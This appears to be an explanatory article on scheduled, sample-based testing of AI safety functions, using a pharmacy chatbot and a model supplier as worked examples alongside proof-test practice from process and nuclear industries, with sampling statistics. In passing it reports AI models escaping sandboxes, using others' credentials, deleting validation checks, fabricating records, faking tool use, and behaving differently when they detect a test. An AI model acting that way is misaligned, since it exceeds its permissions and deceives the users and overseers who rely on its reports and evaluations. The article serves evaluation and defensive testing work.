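# Sampling-based periodic testing of safety functions in AI systems

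## Why safety functions are tested in samples and on a schedule

When it is impractical to check all of a system's safeguards at once, operators can use sampling-based periodic testing to confirm that they still work. They test some of the safeguards, or some of the situations in which a safeguard must act, on one date and others on the next, until they have covered the whole set, and then start again. Chemical plants and nuclear power stations test their emergency equipment in much the same way. Companies that run AI systems have a similar problem. A chat assistant has to refuse a dangerous request, and a warehouse robot has to stop when a person steps in front of it, but either may go weeks without needing to do so. Much of the engineers' method also works for AI systems, though its assumption about why things break does not hold for them.

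A safety function is an action or refusal that a system must carry out, when the need arises, to prevent a stated harm. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) uses the slightly broader definition in the EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers anything that aims to remove or reduce a risk. A petrol tank's safety function might be to close the inlet valves once the fuel reaches a certain height. In a hypothetical AI example, a pharmacy chain's website has a chat assistant that runs on a language model rented from a supplier. When a customer's messages point to an overdose, the assistant must stop giving advice on doses and hand the conversation to a pharmacist. We assume that one conversation in five thousand calls for this.

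### Hidden failures

Customers would complain within the hour if the assistant stopped answering questions about opening hours and repeat prescriptions. But if it stopped handing over conversations about overdoses, the other 4,999 conversations would look the same, and the chain could believe for months that it still had a safeguard. Engineers call this a hidden failure, which nobody notices in normal operation because the broken part is needed only in an emergency. According to *Failure Finding*, an article in the maintenance magazine *Efficient Plant*, only protective devices have hidden failures, and only hidden failures need regular checks, since operators find out about the others without looking.

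The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, involved one failure of each kind. This account comes from *Buncefield*, the report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators who investigated the explosion. Tank 912 had a gauge that displayed the fuel level in the control room and, as a last resort, an independent switch that was supposed to shut off the incoming petrol and sound an alarm. At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck. The petrol kept rising, the switch failed to operate, and by 5:37 fuel was spilling from the vents in the roof. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that lasted five days.

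Supervisors knew that the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and each time they had freed it themselves or called in the contractor. Nobody on the site knew about the problem with the switch. The contractor had fitted it seventeen months earlier, and its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off. Technicians tested the switch periodically, but afterwards they left the lever either in the inoperable position or free to fall into it.

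The investigators found other hidden failures at the same depot. A neighbouring tank had run for at least nine months without such a switch. The control-room screens showed a red emergency stop button that nobody had connected to anything. Several supervisors did not know this, and the contractor never tested the button.

### The proof test

The standard remedy is the proof test, a periodic test meant to reveal failures that would otherwise stay hidden until somebody needs the safety function. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety equipment in the process industries, defines it as a "periodic test performed to detect dangerous hidden failures" so that a repair can return the system to an as-new condition or close to it (quoted in Green and Bell, 2017, *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*). According to *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems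 in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the test is repeated on a schedule because the longer equipment goes untested, the more likely it is to have a dangerous hidden failure.

*Testing and Maintenance*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, sorts tests by how much they are meant to find. A diagnostic test is an automatic check that equipment runs on itself, often while in use. A partial proof test is a planned test for certain faults, and the crew can usually carry it out without disturbing production. A full proof test is meant to reveal every dangerous fault that the automatic checks miss, an ideal that Lundteigen and Rausand say plants often cannot reach. The pharmacy's assistant could have all three kinds of test.

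| Kind of test | In a process plant | In the pharmacy's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous self-check | A level sensor checks its own signal and raises an alarm in the control room | A script sends one fixed overdose message every hour and alerts staff if no handover follows |
| Partial proof test | A technician moves a shutdown valve through a small part of its travel | Testers try plainly worded overdose messages in English and leave other situations out |
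| Full proof test | The crew simulates a high level and checks that the valve closes completely and in time | Testers try every kind of situation that calls for a handover, and follow each one through to the pharmacist's screen |

Good self-checks may justify less frequent proof tests. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has taken part in research on this for digital equipment in nuclear plants. But a self-check detects only the faults its designers anticipated. Locherer and colleagues describe a monitor for an AI system that detects people, which would raise an alarm after, for example, five missed detections in successive frames. To count those misses, the monitor needs another way to establish that a person was there. A monitor for the pharmacy would likewise need to detect the overdose that the assistant had missed.

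Even a test intended to be complete can miss failures, because test conditions differ from those of an emergency. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that nobody starts a fire to test the fire detectors on an offshore platform. HSE gives the example of explosion-suppression canisters, which a test would destroy. Green and Bell mention testers who never check whether a valve closes fully. Engineers measure a test's completeness as test coverage, the share of possible dangerous failures that the test would reveal if they were present. Later tests miss the remaining failures too, so these accumulate. Green and Bell calculated that, after ten years of annual tests on a component, 90% coverage leaves the average probability of failure on demand nearly twice as high as perfect tests would, and 50% coverage leaves it more than five times as high.

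The pharmacy has one advantage over the oil company. Its tester can send the assistant the same kind of overdose message that a frightened customer would send, though this works only if the assistant is set up as it is for customers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026) lists two lapses that inspectors watch for, and both could happen at the pharmacy. One is "preconditioning", in which staff adjust equipment just before a test so that it passes. The pharmacy would do the same if it tidied up the assistant's instructions before each round. The other is failing to return equipment to its working position after a test, as happened at Buncefield. The pharmacy could repeat that mistake by switching off a filter for a test and forgetting to turn it back on.

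A system can also pass a test when one of its parts is broken. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a shutdown valve that two separate systems can close, each through its own control valve. When the shutdown valve closes in a test, the crew cannot always tell whether both control valves responded or just one. Similarly, if the pharmacy uses both the model and a separate filter to detect overdose messages, a successful handover may not show whether both detected the message or just one.

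### Why nobody can test an AI safety function on every input

A level switch has one input that matters and one correct response, and a technician can check every item in its test procedure. Green and Bell say the procedure should specify the point at which the switch must act, with a tolerance; the action that should follow, such as closing a particular valve; and the time this may take.

The assistant has no such short list of possible inputs. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. That allows about 10^100 different messages of twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Users can mention an overdose in a plain statement, a misspelt question about how many tablets is too many, a worried remark about a toddler or a sentence in Polish.

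The assistant's reply also depends on what the customer wrote earlier in the conversation. A sentence that triggers the handover when it opens a chat may fail to trigger it after forty exchanges about hay fever. To be exhaustive, testers would have to try each sentence after every possible history. They would also have to repeat each trial many times, because assistants commonly choose their words partly at random and can reply differently to the same message. A handover that fails one time in a hundred will pass ten trials in a row about nine times out of ten.

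The underlying problem is that nobody has a specification that pairs inputs with correct outputs, which Locherer and colleagues call the semantic gap. In conventional safety engineering, each requirement links to a piece of hardware or software that an engineer can test. In a learned model, the behaviour that matters can't be separated from the rest, so nobody can test the part that deals with overdoses on its own. Scoring is also awkward, because somebody has to decide whether a reply that suggests asking a pharmacist and then gives a dose anyway counts as a pass.

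The gap also undermines any coverage figure. Green and Bell recommend estimating coverage from engineering judgement and a list of the ways each component can fail. Engineers can write such a list for a valve, but nobody knows how to complete one for a language model, so a claim of "90% coverage" for the assistant would be a guess.

Testers therefore have to sample. The University of York's guidance *Verification of the learned model* sets the more manageable target of gathering evidence about all the *defined* operating scenarios, using test data that developers kept out of training. Someone has to define these scenarios first, and the pharmacy can do so by dividing the relevant situations into behaviour groups, which are sets of situations that it expects to pass or fail together. One group might be overdoses that a customer states outright, another overdoses that come up late in a long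 chat, and a third overdoses in children. A few conversations from each group then stand in for the rest of it. If the situations in a group don't pass or fail together as expected, a pass for the group will be misleading.

Suppose the pharmacy has twelve groups and its pharmacists have time to score the results for four a month. It tests groups one to four in January, five to eight in February and nine to twelve in March, then returns to the first four in April. Testing a different part in each round until all have been tested is called rotation.

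TSTF, an American nuclear industry task force, proposed a similar arrangement to the industry's regulator in *Staggered Integrated ESFAS Testing (WCAP-15830)* (2003). Emergency equipment in a reactor comes in duplicate sets, or trains. The plants covered by the proposal tested every train at each refuelling stop, typically 18 months apart. TSTF wanted them to test one train per stop, so that a plant with two trains would test each of them every three years. It conceded that this made an undetected failure more likely, and the proposal required plants to calculate the added risk. In return, it expected less wear on pumps, fewer valves in unusual positions, less radiation for the staff and lower costs. Most of these gains don't apply to the pharmacy, where a test conversation wears nothing out. The pharmacy rotates its tests almost entirely to save money and pharmacists' time, and if it had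 enough of both to test all twelve groups every month, it should.

### Wear and change

The usual calculations for proof tests assume that components fail at a constant rate. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that this holds during a component's useful life, and that plants need to replace the component before it starts to wear out. A valve that passed its test in January has about the same small chance of failing in any week after that, so the chance that it has failed grows steadily with the time since that test.

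A language model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, do not change with age. If the assistant handed over 99% of overdose conversations in January and really hands over only 90% in June, something else has changed. The supplier may have replaced the model, or the pharmacy's staff may have rewritten the assistant's instructions, adjusted the filter or connected a new drug database. The system may also have stayed the same while the conditions around it changed: the chain opened shops in another region, a new slang name for a drug caught on, or people who wanted doses from the assistant shared a wording that got past the safeguard. Locherer and colleagues likewise warn that new hazards can emerge through drift after the developers have finished their analysis.

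For an AI system, the age of a test result matters less than what has changed since the test. A pass from January is just as informative in May if nothing has changed, but it may be uninformative by March if the supplier replaced the model in February. Changes in customers and attacks can build up gradually, more like wear, but they don't follow a steady rate that a data sheet could list.

Change can cause problems in machinery too. The switch at Buncefield had not worn out. The site had replaced its switches in 2004, and the investigators criticised the lack of a formal "management of change" process, in which engineers would have asked what the new design required of the people who tested it. Industries with long experience therefore test periodically and also check the effects of changes. HSE tells its inspectors to look for periodic testing and, separately, for management of change, including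 control over who can alter the software. NRC inspectors check both scheduled tests and the tests that follow maintenance. The FDA, the American medical regulator, warns in *General Principles of Software Validation* that a software change that looks small and local can affect the whole system. It says developers should analyse every change and also retest the parts that they did not touch but might have disturbed.

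The pharmacy needs both defences too. For announced changes, it needs a retest rule that sets in advance how much to test again after each kind of change. The most serious changes require a full retest of every behaviour group and component, because the earlier results no longer count as evidence. Scheduled testing is the defence against unannounced changes. These include silent updates, in which a supplier alters the system's behaviour without disclosing a named version and date, and shifts in customers and attacks, which nobody can announce. Scheduled testing helps with new attacks only if the testers keep adding them to the tests.

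How soon scheduled testing detects an unannounced change depends on what the change broke. If an update in mid-January breaks the handover in all twelve groups, the February round will very probably show it. If the update breaks it only in the first group, which the pharmacy tested at the start of January, the pharmacy will not test that group again until April. If the supplier also updates the model every month, the January, February and March results come from three different versions of the system, and the pharmacy does not have a complete set of results for any of them.

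## Defining the safety function and choosing the tests

Before the pharmacy runs its first round of tests, someone has to write down what the assistant must do and what counts as a failure. This definition has to be more specific than "the assistant is safe". It should be as definite as the procedure for testing a level switch, so that two testers can read the same conversation and agree on whether it passed.

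The company that supplies the pharmacy's model has the same job on a larger scale. Suppose it also sells a general-purpose assistant to the public and to software developers, and the assistant must not help anyone cause serious harm. The company relies on two safeguards. It has trained the model to refuse requests for such help, and it runs an output classifier, a separate, smaller model that checks each reply and blocks it if it contains dangerous help.

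### From "safe" to a testable requirement

The company's requirement has four parts.

| Part | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Harm | Somebody uses the assistant's help to kill, injure, abuse or defraud people |
| Required action | The model refuses, or the classifier blocks the reply before the user sees it |
| Failure | At any point in the conversation, the user receives something that would be of real help in causing the harm |
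| Configuration | The system as customers use it, with its normal instructions, classifier, routing, tools and reasoning setting |

Defining the harm comes first because it determines what to score. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety evaluation measures whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be, rather than what the model is capable of. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes innocent requests, such as questions about the right dose of a drug, which the pharmacy's assistant gets all day.

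The required action has to suit the harm, and refusal isn't always suitable. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's view that with a user in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". On its site, Anthropic shows such users a banner that points them to helplines and trained professionals. If the supplier in our example grouped conversations about suicide with requests for bomb instructions and required refusal for both, an assistant that refused to engage with suicidal users would pass every test. The supplier should therefore treat conversations about suicide as a separate safety function with its own required action.

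The definition of failure covers the whole conversation. Anthropic recommends this too. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that one inappropriate response at any point in Anthropic's simulated conversations fails the model. A reply that opens with a warning and then gives the instructions also fails, although automated graders sometimes pass such replies because of the warning. Specialists should decide what counts as "real help", because a chemist can tell a dangerous synthesis route from a textbook paragraph and most testers can't.

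An assistant that refused everything would meet this requirement. The company therefore keeps a separate set of harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones, such as how to protect a water plant from intruders, and counts how many the assistant refuses. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a public index that similarly scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

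### Testing the system that customers use

Customers use a model's weights as part of a larger system. The operator starts every conversation with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. Classifiers may check inputs and outputs, and routing rules may send some messages to a cheaper model. The model may also have tools such as a web browser, and a setting controls how much it reasons before it answers. Any of these can change whether a dangerous request succeeds.

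Instructions alone can substantially change a test's results. Anthropic's Siren test gives Claude models routine tasks in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with a deliberately weak boundary and something useful just outside it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent models looked or reached outside the sandbox 21–32% of the time, across more than 1,700 scenarios. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate dropped to about 2% or less. A tester who used the wrong system prompt could therefore misestimate the rate by a factor of ten. The reasoning setting also matters. Cisco found that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a substantially different threat profile when its reasoning was off.

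Developers sometimes switch safeguards off to see how the model behaves by itself. Siren ran without the protections that Anthropic ships with its products, and Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out that Siren's rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use. Tests like this are useful for improving the training, but they can't show whether the product meets its requirement.

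The supplier tests the assembled system and records which safeguard stopped each request. Suppose it sends 300 dangerous requests, the model refuses 290, the classifier blocks eight of the ten remaining replies, and two reach the user. The system has failed on two items out of 300, which may be acceptable. But the classifier received only ten dangerous replies, too few to judge how well it works. If the model had refused all 300, the classifier could have been off all week without anyone noticing. The same problem arises with a shutdown valve that two separate systems can close, and the remedy is to test the hidden part directly. The company therefore keeps a file of dangerous replies and feeds them straight to the classifier.

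Whole-system tests are also noisier. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that each step from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variance. The company can limit this variance by recording the version of every part of the configuration in each round, but the pharmacy mostly can't, because it knows only what the supplier tells it.

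### Forty-eight behaviour groups

The company lists twelve kinds of request that the assistant must refuse: help with biological weapons, chemical weapons, nuclear weapons, explosives, illegal firearms, malicious software, attacks on power and water systems, violent attacks on people, terrorist recruitment, child sexual abuse, human trafficking and large-scale fraud. Each kind can arrive in four settings: the chat window; the API, through which developers' own software calls the model, often with a system prompt they wrote; tool use, where the model can browse or run code; and long conversations. Twelve kinds in four settings make 48 behaviour groups.

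Different kinds of failure can move in opposite directions when a model changes, so a single score for "harmful requests", though simpler, can hide these changes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations for several OpenAI models. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 cases per 100,000 replies, while help with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9.

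The settings need separate groups for a similar reason. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages but in only 56% of longer conversations. For the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 98.6% and 86%. Testing Opus 4.1 on single messages alone would have missed the problem, though length may not explain the whole gap, since longer scenarios can be harder in other ways.

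Some requests are dangerous only when combined over a conversation. Kumari describes an example from Anthropic's paper in which the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems innocent, but together they amount to preparation for a romance scam. The supplier classifies this as fraud in long conversations, and no single-message test item could replace it.

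The settings overlap, because a developer's software can hold a long conversation in which the model uses tools. The company applies its rules in a fixed order so that each item falls into exactly one group. Items with more than ten user messages count as long conversations. Of the rest, those with tools count as tool use, and the others are either chat or API.

The grouping is still a guess about which situations pass and fail together, and the company should check it against the results. If the safety function fails five times as often on requests for malicious software in Polish as in English, the two languages need separate groups for those requests. But every extra group costs money to test. Each group gets 300 test items, and the company tests 12 groups a week, so it runs 3,600 items a week and covers all 48 groups in four weeks, for a total of 14,400 items. (Whether 300 is enough depends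 on how small a change the company needs to detect.) Splitting every group into ten languages would make 480 groups, and a full rotation would take 40 weeks at the same pace.

### Where the test items come from

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) sorts the company's methods into static evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. "Alignment" here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A scheduled test can draw its items from roughly matching sources: sets written in advance, recordings of real use, and deliberate attacks.

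| Source | Good for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed written set | Comparing versions on identical items; rare but severe requests | Covers only what the writers thought of |
| Adversarial search | Finding failures that nobody anticipated | Gives no idea of how often they happen in real use |
| Replayed traffic | Estimating how often failures happen in real use | Contains few rare requests; raises privacy problems |

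Written sets are a natural basis for a rotation because the same questions are repeated. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI uses its static evaluations to compare generations of models, catch regressions and check that fixes have worked. Sets can also include longer conversations. Kumari reports that Anthropic has one model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. This is closer to how people extract dangerous information, but the conversations are no longer identical from one round to the next.

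In an adversarial search, people or AI systems try to make the assistant fail. OpenAI gives its auditing agents a lot of computing power for this. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) lists some of what they found: models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were in their way, and fabricated records without telling the user. These discoveries are valuable, but their number depends on the auditors' access and resources, so a supplier that doubles its search budget may find twice as many failures even if the assistant hasn't changed.

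Reusing attacks found in a search can also make a later version look safer than it is. Suppose the company attacks the January version until it has 100 successful attacks, then runs the same 100 on the February version, and only 60 succeed. That drop overstates the improvement, because the company picked attacks that had worked in January, and some worked only by luck. The company should rerun the attacks on the January version and compare February with that second result. The attacks would still be fitted to January's weaknesses, so a fair comparison also needs a fresh search of the February version with the same budget.

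Real incidents can also supply test items. OpenAI built evaluations from the failures of a model it was using internally for long tasks. It found that improving on those evaluations led to safer behaviour in production, which is evidence that few test sets have.

### Replaying real traffic

In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, its method for the third source. Williams and colleagues take a uniform sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and a grading model labels it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven of these involve disallowed content, such as help with violence, and the rest are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to real traffic to check how accurately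 the simulation forecast the model's behaviour. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

Their best-known result is that the method correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, against 54% for a standard test. Those percentages come from only 13 cases, with 12 correct predictions against seven. The researchers had 27 cases, made up of nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model, but the percentages cover only those in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Over all 27 cases, the method was right 20 times and the standard test 16 times. The standard test was one particular set, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Three of its six misses were on extremism, where the set produced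 no failures for any model and so could not register a change. Anyone whose written items all pass may miss changes for the same reason.

Deployment Simulation did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common in GPT-5.4 as it had been in the previous model. It was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds, and no better overall. The researchers settled on the final forecasts after the release, but before looking at the results. The method did better on the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where it was more accurate for eight. This is encouraging because scheduled tests are meant to catch changes, but nobody knows beforehand which rates will change.

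OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21 and concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences in configuration between the replay set-up and the live product, rather than from changes in what users asked.

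Replaying a random sample doesn't work for rare dangers. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If the pharmacy's assistant missed one handover in a hundred, it would fail once in 500,000 conversations, and even less often per message. The pharmacy would have to pick out the overdose conversations first, and it would need about 1.5 million conversations to collect 300 of them.

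The supplier has more traffic and can select conversations in the same way, but it should select them by what the user asked, regardless of how the old model replied. If it picked the conversations in which the old model failed, it would get another set of challenging prompts. Selecting by request gives the share of dangerous requests that succeed, which is what the requirement is about.

Replays also suit some settings better than others:

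- In chat they work much as OpenAI describes.
- For the API the supplier may have none. Williams and colleagues left out API and business traffic altogether, and developers may not want their customers' conversations reused.
- For tool use, the company has to simulate the tools, since it would be reckless to let an untested model act on live systems. In an experiment with OpenAI's internal coding work, a second model played the part of the tools. With access to the original code and to records of earlier tool calls, it produced results that a detector could barely tell from real ones: the detector picked the fake 49.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.
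- In long conversations, the earlier replies come from the old model. The new model writes only one, so a replay can't show whether it would have let the conversation get that far.

Outsiders can use public conversations instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines this option, and Williams and colleagues tested it on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The public data is therefore good enough to show roughly which failures are common.

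In the worked example, each group's 300 items are 100 written ones, 100 from adversarial search and 100 from real traffic. In the API groups, written items replace the missing traffic. A group's overall failure rate depends on this mix, so it doesn't directly measure how often the safety function fails in real use. If the mix stays the same, though, the company can compare a group's rate from one round to the next.

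### How test items lose their value

A model's weights don't wear out, but test items become less informative over time, most often because they are reused. When an item fails, developers fix the problem, sometimes by training the model on that conversation. The item then passes in every later round, whether or not the model handles similar requests correctly. After a year, the assistant may do very well on the test items while the company has little idea how it does on anything else.

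Items can also get into the training data by accident, most easily if somebody has published them. A model may then pass only because it recognises the question. The effect isn't always large. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report that accompanies the model, describes 11 problems in BrowseComp, a test of web research, that the model had solved in unintended ways. With the leaked material removed, the model still got eight of the 11 right, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. BrowseComp measures ability, however, and refusals may not hold up as well.

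The third cause, which is harder to deal with, is that models can often tell they are in a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked it whether each was a test or real use. It labeled 98.9–100% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It seems to have recognized the tests from obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

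*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, examines both whether models recognise a test when asked and whether they bring it up unprompted. In the OpenAI data, GPT-5.2 could identify practically every conversation in a set of scheming tests as a test, but it mentioned being tested in only 27% of them. Forkast reports that such remarks fell from 43% of samples with an early GPT-5.5 to 16% with GPT-5.6 Sol. So the newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may just mention them less.

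A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse in it than in real use. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns of models that present themselves as safer than they are, and according to OpenAI, awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar moments of real programming work. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

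The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because ignoring a warning then looked like the right answer. Hsu and Arnesen checked this explanation with an experiment and found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, while telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample, but the experiment makes the explanation more convincing than the correlation alone would.

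A model may also do something harmful because it thinks nobody can get hurt. When Anthropic recreated one of its security incidents in a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying this result to real situations.

Since the bias can go either way, the supplier can't correct for it by adding a few points to its failure rate. Comparisons between rounds would still work if the bias stayed constant, but OpenAI says each generation of models is better at spotting tests, so a change of model can alter the bias as well as the behaviour.

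### Keeping the items fresh

The supplier can begin by checking how easily its test items can be told apart from real conversations. It mixes the two, asks a separate model to pick out the tests, and rewrites the items that the model identifies too easily. It won't get the detection rate down to zero, and needn't try, because some real conversations look like tests too. In OpenAI's study, many of the real conversations wrongly flagged as tests came from users who were trying out the model.

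It can also hide the items. A small team holds them, publishes none, and keeps them away from the people who train the model. Rounds can still be compared with each other, but outsiders cannot check the items or run them on a rival's system, so the company may want a public set as well. The pharmacy can only partly hide its items, because every item it sends passes through the supplier's computers. It should at least find out whether the supplier stores those conversations or trains on them.

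Hidden items still go out of date as the developers respond to the results, so the company also has to replace some of them. If it swaps 60 of each group's 300 items each time the group is tested, taking 20 from each source, two successive rounds share 240 items. After five swaps, or 20 weeks, none of the original items is left. The company can then compare January with June only through a series of comparisons between overlapping sets, each of which adds some error.

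New items can also make it look as if the system has changed. Suppose the group for fraud in chat fails on 6 items in one round and 15 in the next. If 5 of the 240 shared items failed in both rounds, the whole increase came from the new items, of which 10 out of 60 failed. The assistant may have become worse at handling that sort of request, or the new items may be harder than the ones they replaced. The company can find out by running the new items on the old version, if it still has it. It is safer to run new items alongside the old ones for one round before including them in the results. That adds 720 items a week, a fifth of the normal load.

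Once developers have used a test item for training, it should no longer count towards the failure rate. The company can keep it on a separate list, used only to check that old problems haven't come back.

The remaining remedy is to keep the timing secret, so that staff can't precondition the system before a test. Outside evaluators of AI systems rarely get to choose when to test. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that companies often give them just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. The supplier's own testers could pick a random day each week and send the test items from ordinary-looking accounts, mixed in with normal traffic.

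Random timing makes the rounds slightly harder to compare. If the day in each week is chosen at random, the gap between two tests of the same group varies from 22 to 34 days instead of always being 28. Spreading the items out also increases the chance that somebody changes the system partway through a group, which would leave the company with results from two configurations under one date. It is better to choose the starting time at random and then finish each group within a few hours.

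## Deciding how many tests each round needs

The supplier runs 300 test items in each behaviour group, but the failure rate in a group could be above zero even if all 300 pass. An assistant that complies with one dangerous request in a thousand has about a three in four chance of passing all 300. The company can calculate how high the failure rate could be before 300 passes became implausible, and use the same calculation to decide how many items to run.

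### What a clean result supports

Call the failure rate p. Each item then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent items all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The company looks for the value of p at which this falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 300 items, p is 0.99%. If the true failure rate were higher, the chance of all 300 passing would have been less than 5%, so 0.99% is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The 95% means that a tester who always sets limits this way will set them too low at most 5% of the time.

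The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, the Canadian statistician Hanley published the rule in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* For example, if a new operation has harmed none of its first 30 patients, the true rate of harm could still be nearly one in ten.

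Turned round, the formula gives the number of passes that the company needs:

| Failure rate to rule out | Passes in one group | Passes in all 48 groups | Time at 3,600 items a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 14,352 | 4 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 143,760 | 40 weeks |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,437,888 | 7.7 years |

These figures require a perfect score. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. If the company wants to tolerate one failure and still support 1%, it needs 473 items. It probably should plan for some failures, because an assistant with a true rate of 0.1%, well inside the target, would still fail at least once in about 12 of the 48 groups. (Detecting a rise from one round to the next is a separate calculation, and usually needs more items.)

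The company tests 12 groups a week. If all 3,600 items pass, the formula gives a limit of 0.083%, but that limit applies only to the average failure rate across those 12 groups. If eleven groups never failed and the twelfth failed 1% of the time, the average would be 0.083%. For any single group, such as requests for chemical weapons through the API, the limit is still 1% because only 300 of the passes came from that group. The week's results also provide no evidence about the 36 groups that the company didn't test.

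Testing many groups also makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. If all 48 groups had a true failure rate of 1%, two or three would probably pass all 300 items. To be 95% confident in all 48 limits at once, the company can divide the 5% chance of error by 48, but this raises the failure-rate limit that 300 passes support for each group from about 1% to 2.3%.

The groups can have different targets. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) argues that the minimum performance should come from a risk analysis. A 1% failure rate might be tolerable for a common type of fraud but far too high for biological weapons. But giving just the four biological weapons groups 2,995 items each would use more than three weeks of the company's testing.

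### Components that can be counted

The formula treats the supply of possible requests as endless, which in practice it is, but the number of components is fixed. Suppose the output classifier runs as 200 copies on different servers, and some may be out of date or switched off. Each week a technician picks 20 copies at random and feeds each one a dangerous reply from the company's file.

If D of the 200 copies are faulty, the first copy picked is sound with probability (200 − D)/200. If it is sound, the second is sound with probability (199 − D)/199, and so on. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives the chance that every check passes, which is 5.3% with 26 faulty copies and 4.7% with 27. Twenty clean checks therefore rule out 27 or more faulty copies at 95% confidence, but there could still be up to 26, or 13% of the total.

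The ordinary formula gives 13.9% for 20 items, so knowing the total hardly helps when the sample is a tenth of it, though it helps more with larger samples. After 100 clean checks, at most four copies could be faulty at the same level of confidence, and after 200 none could be. If only one copy were faulty, the technician would have to check 190 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Rotation works well here. If the technician checks 20 copies that haven't been checked yet each week, all 200 will be covered in ten weeks. Choosing 20 at random from all 200 each week would leave about a third unchecked after the same period. Both figures assume that one check is enough to show whether a copy works and that no copy changes after its check.

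### Why similar items count for less

Writers who are short of ideas write variations of existing questions. For example, a group's 300 items might really be 50 questions, each in six paraphrases. If the assistant refuses one version of a question about nerve agents, it will probably refuse the other five, so the company learns less from those five than it would from five new questions.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work in 1965:

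design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

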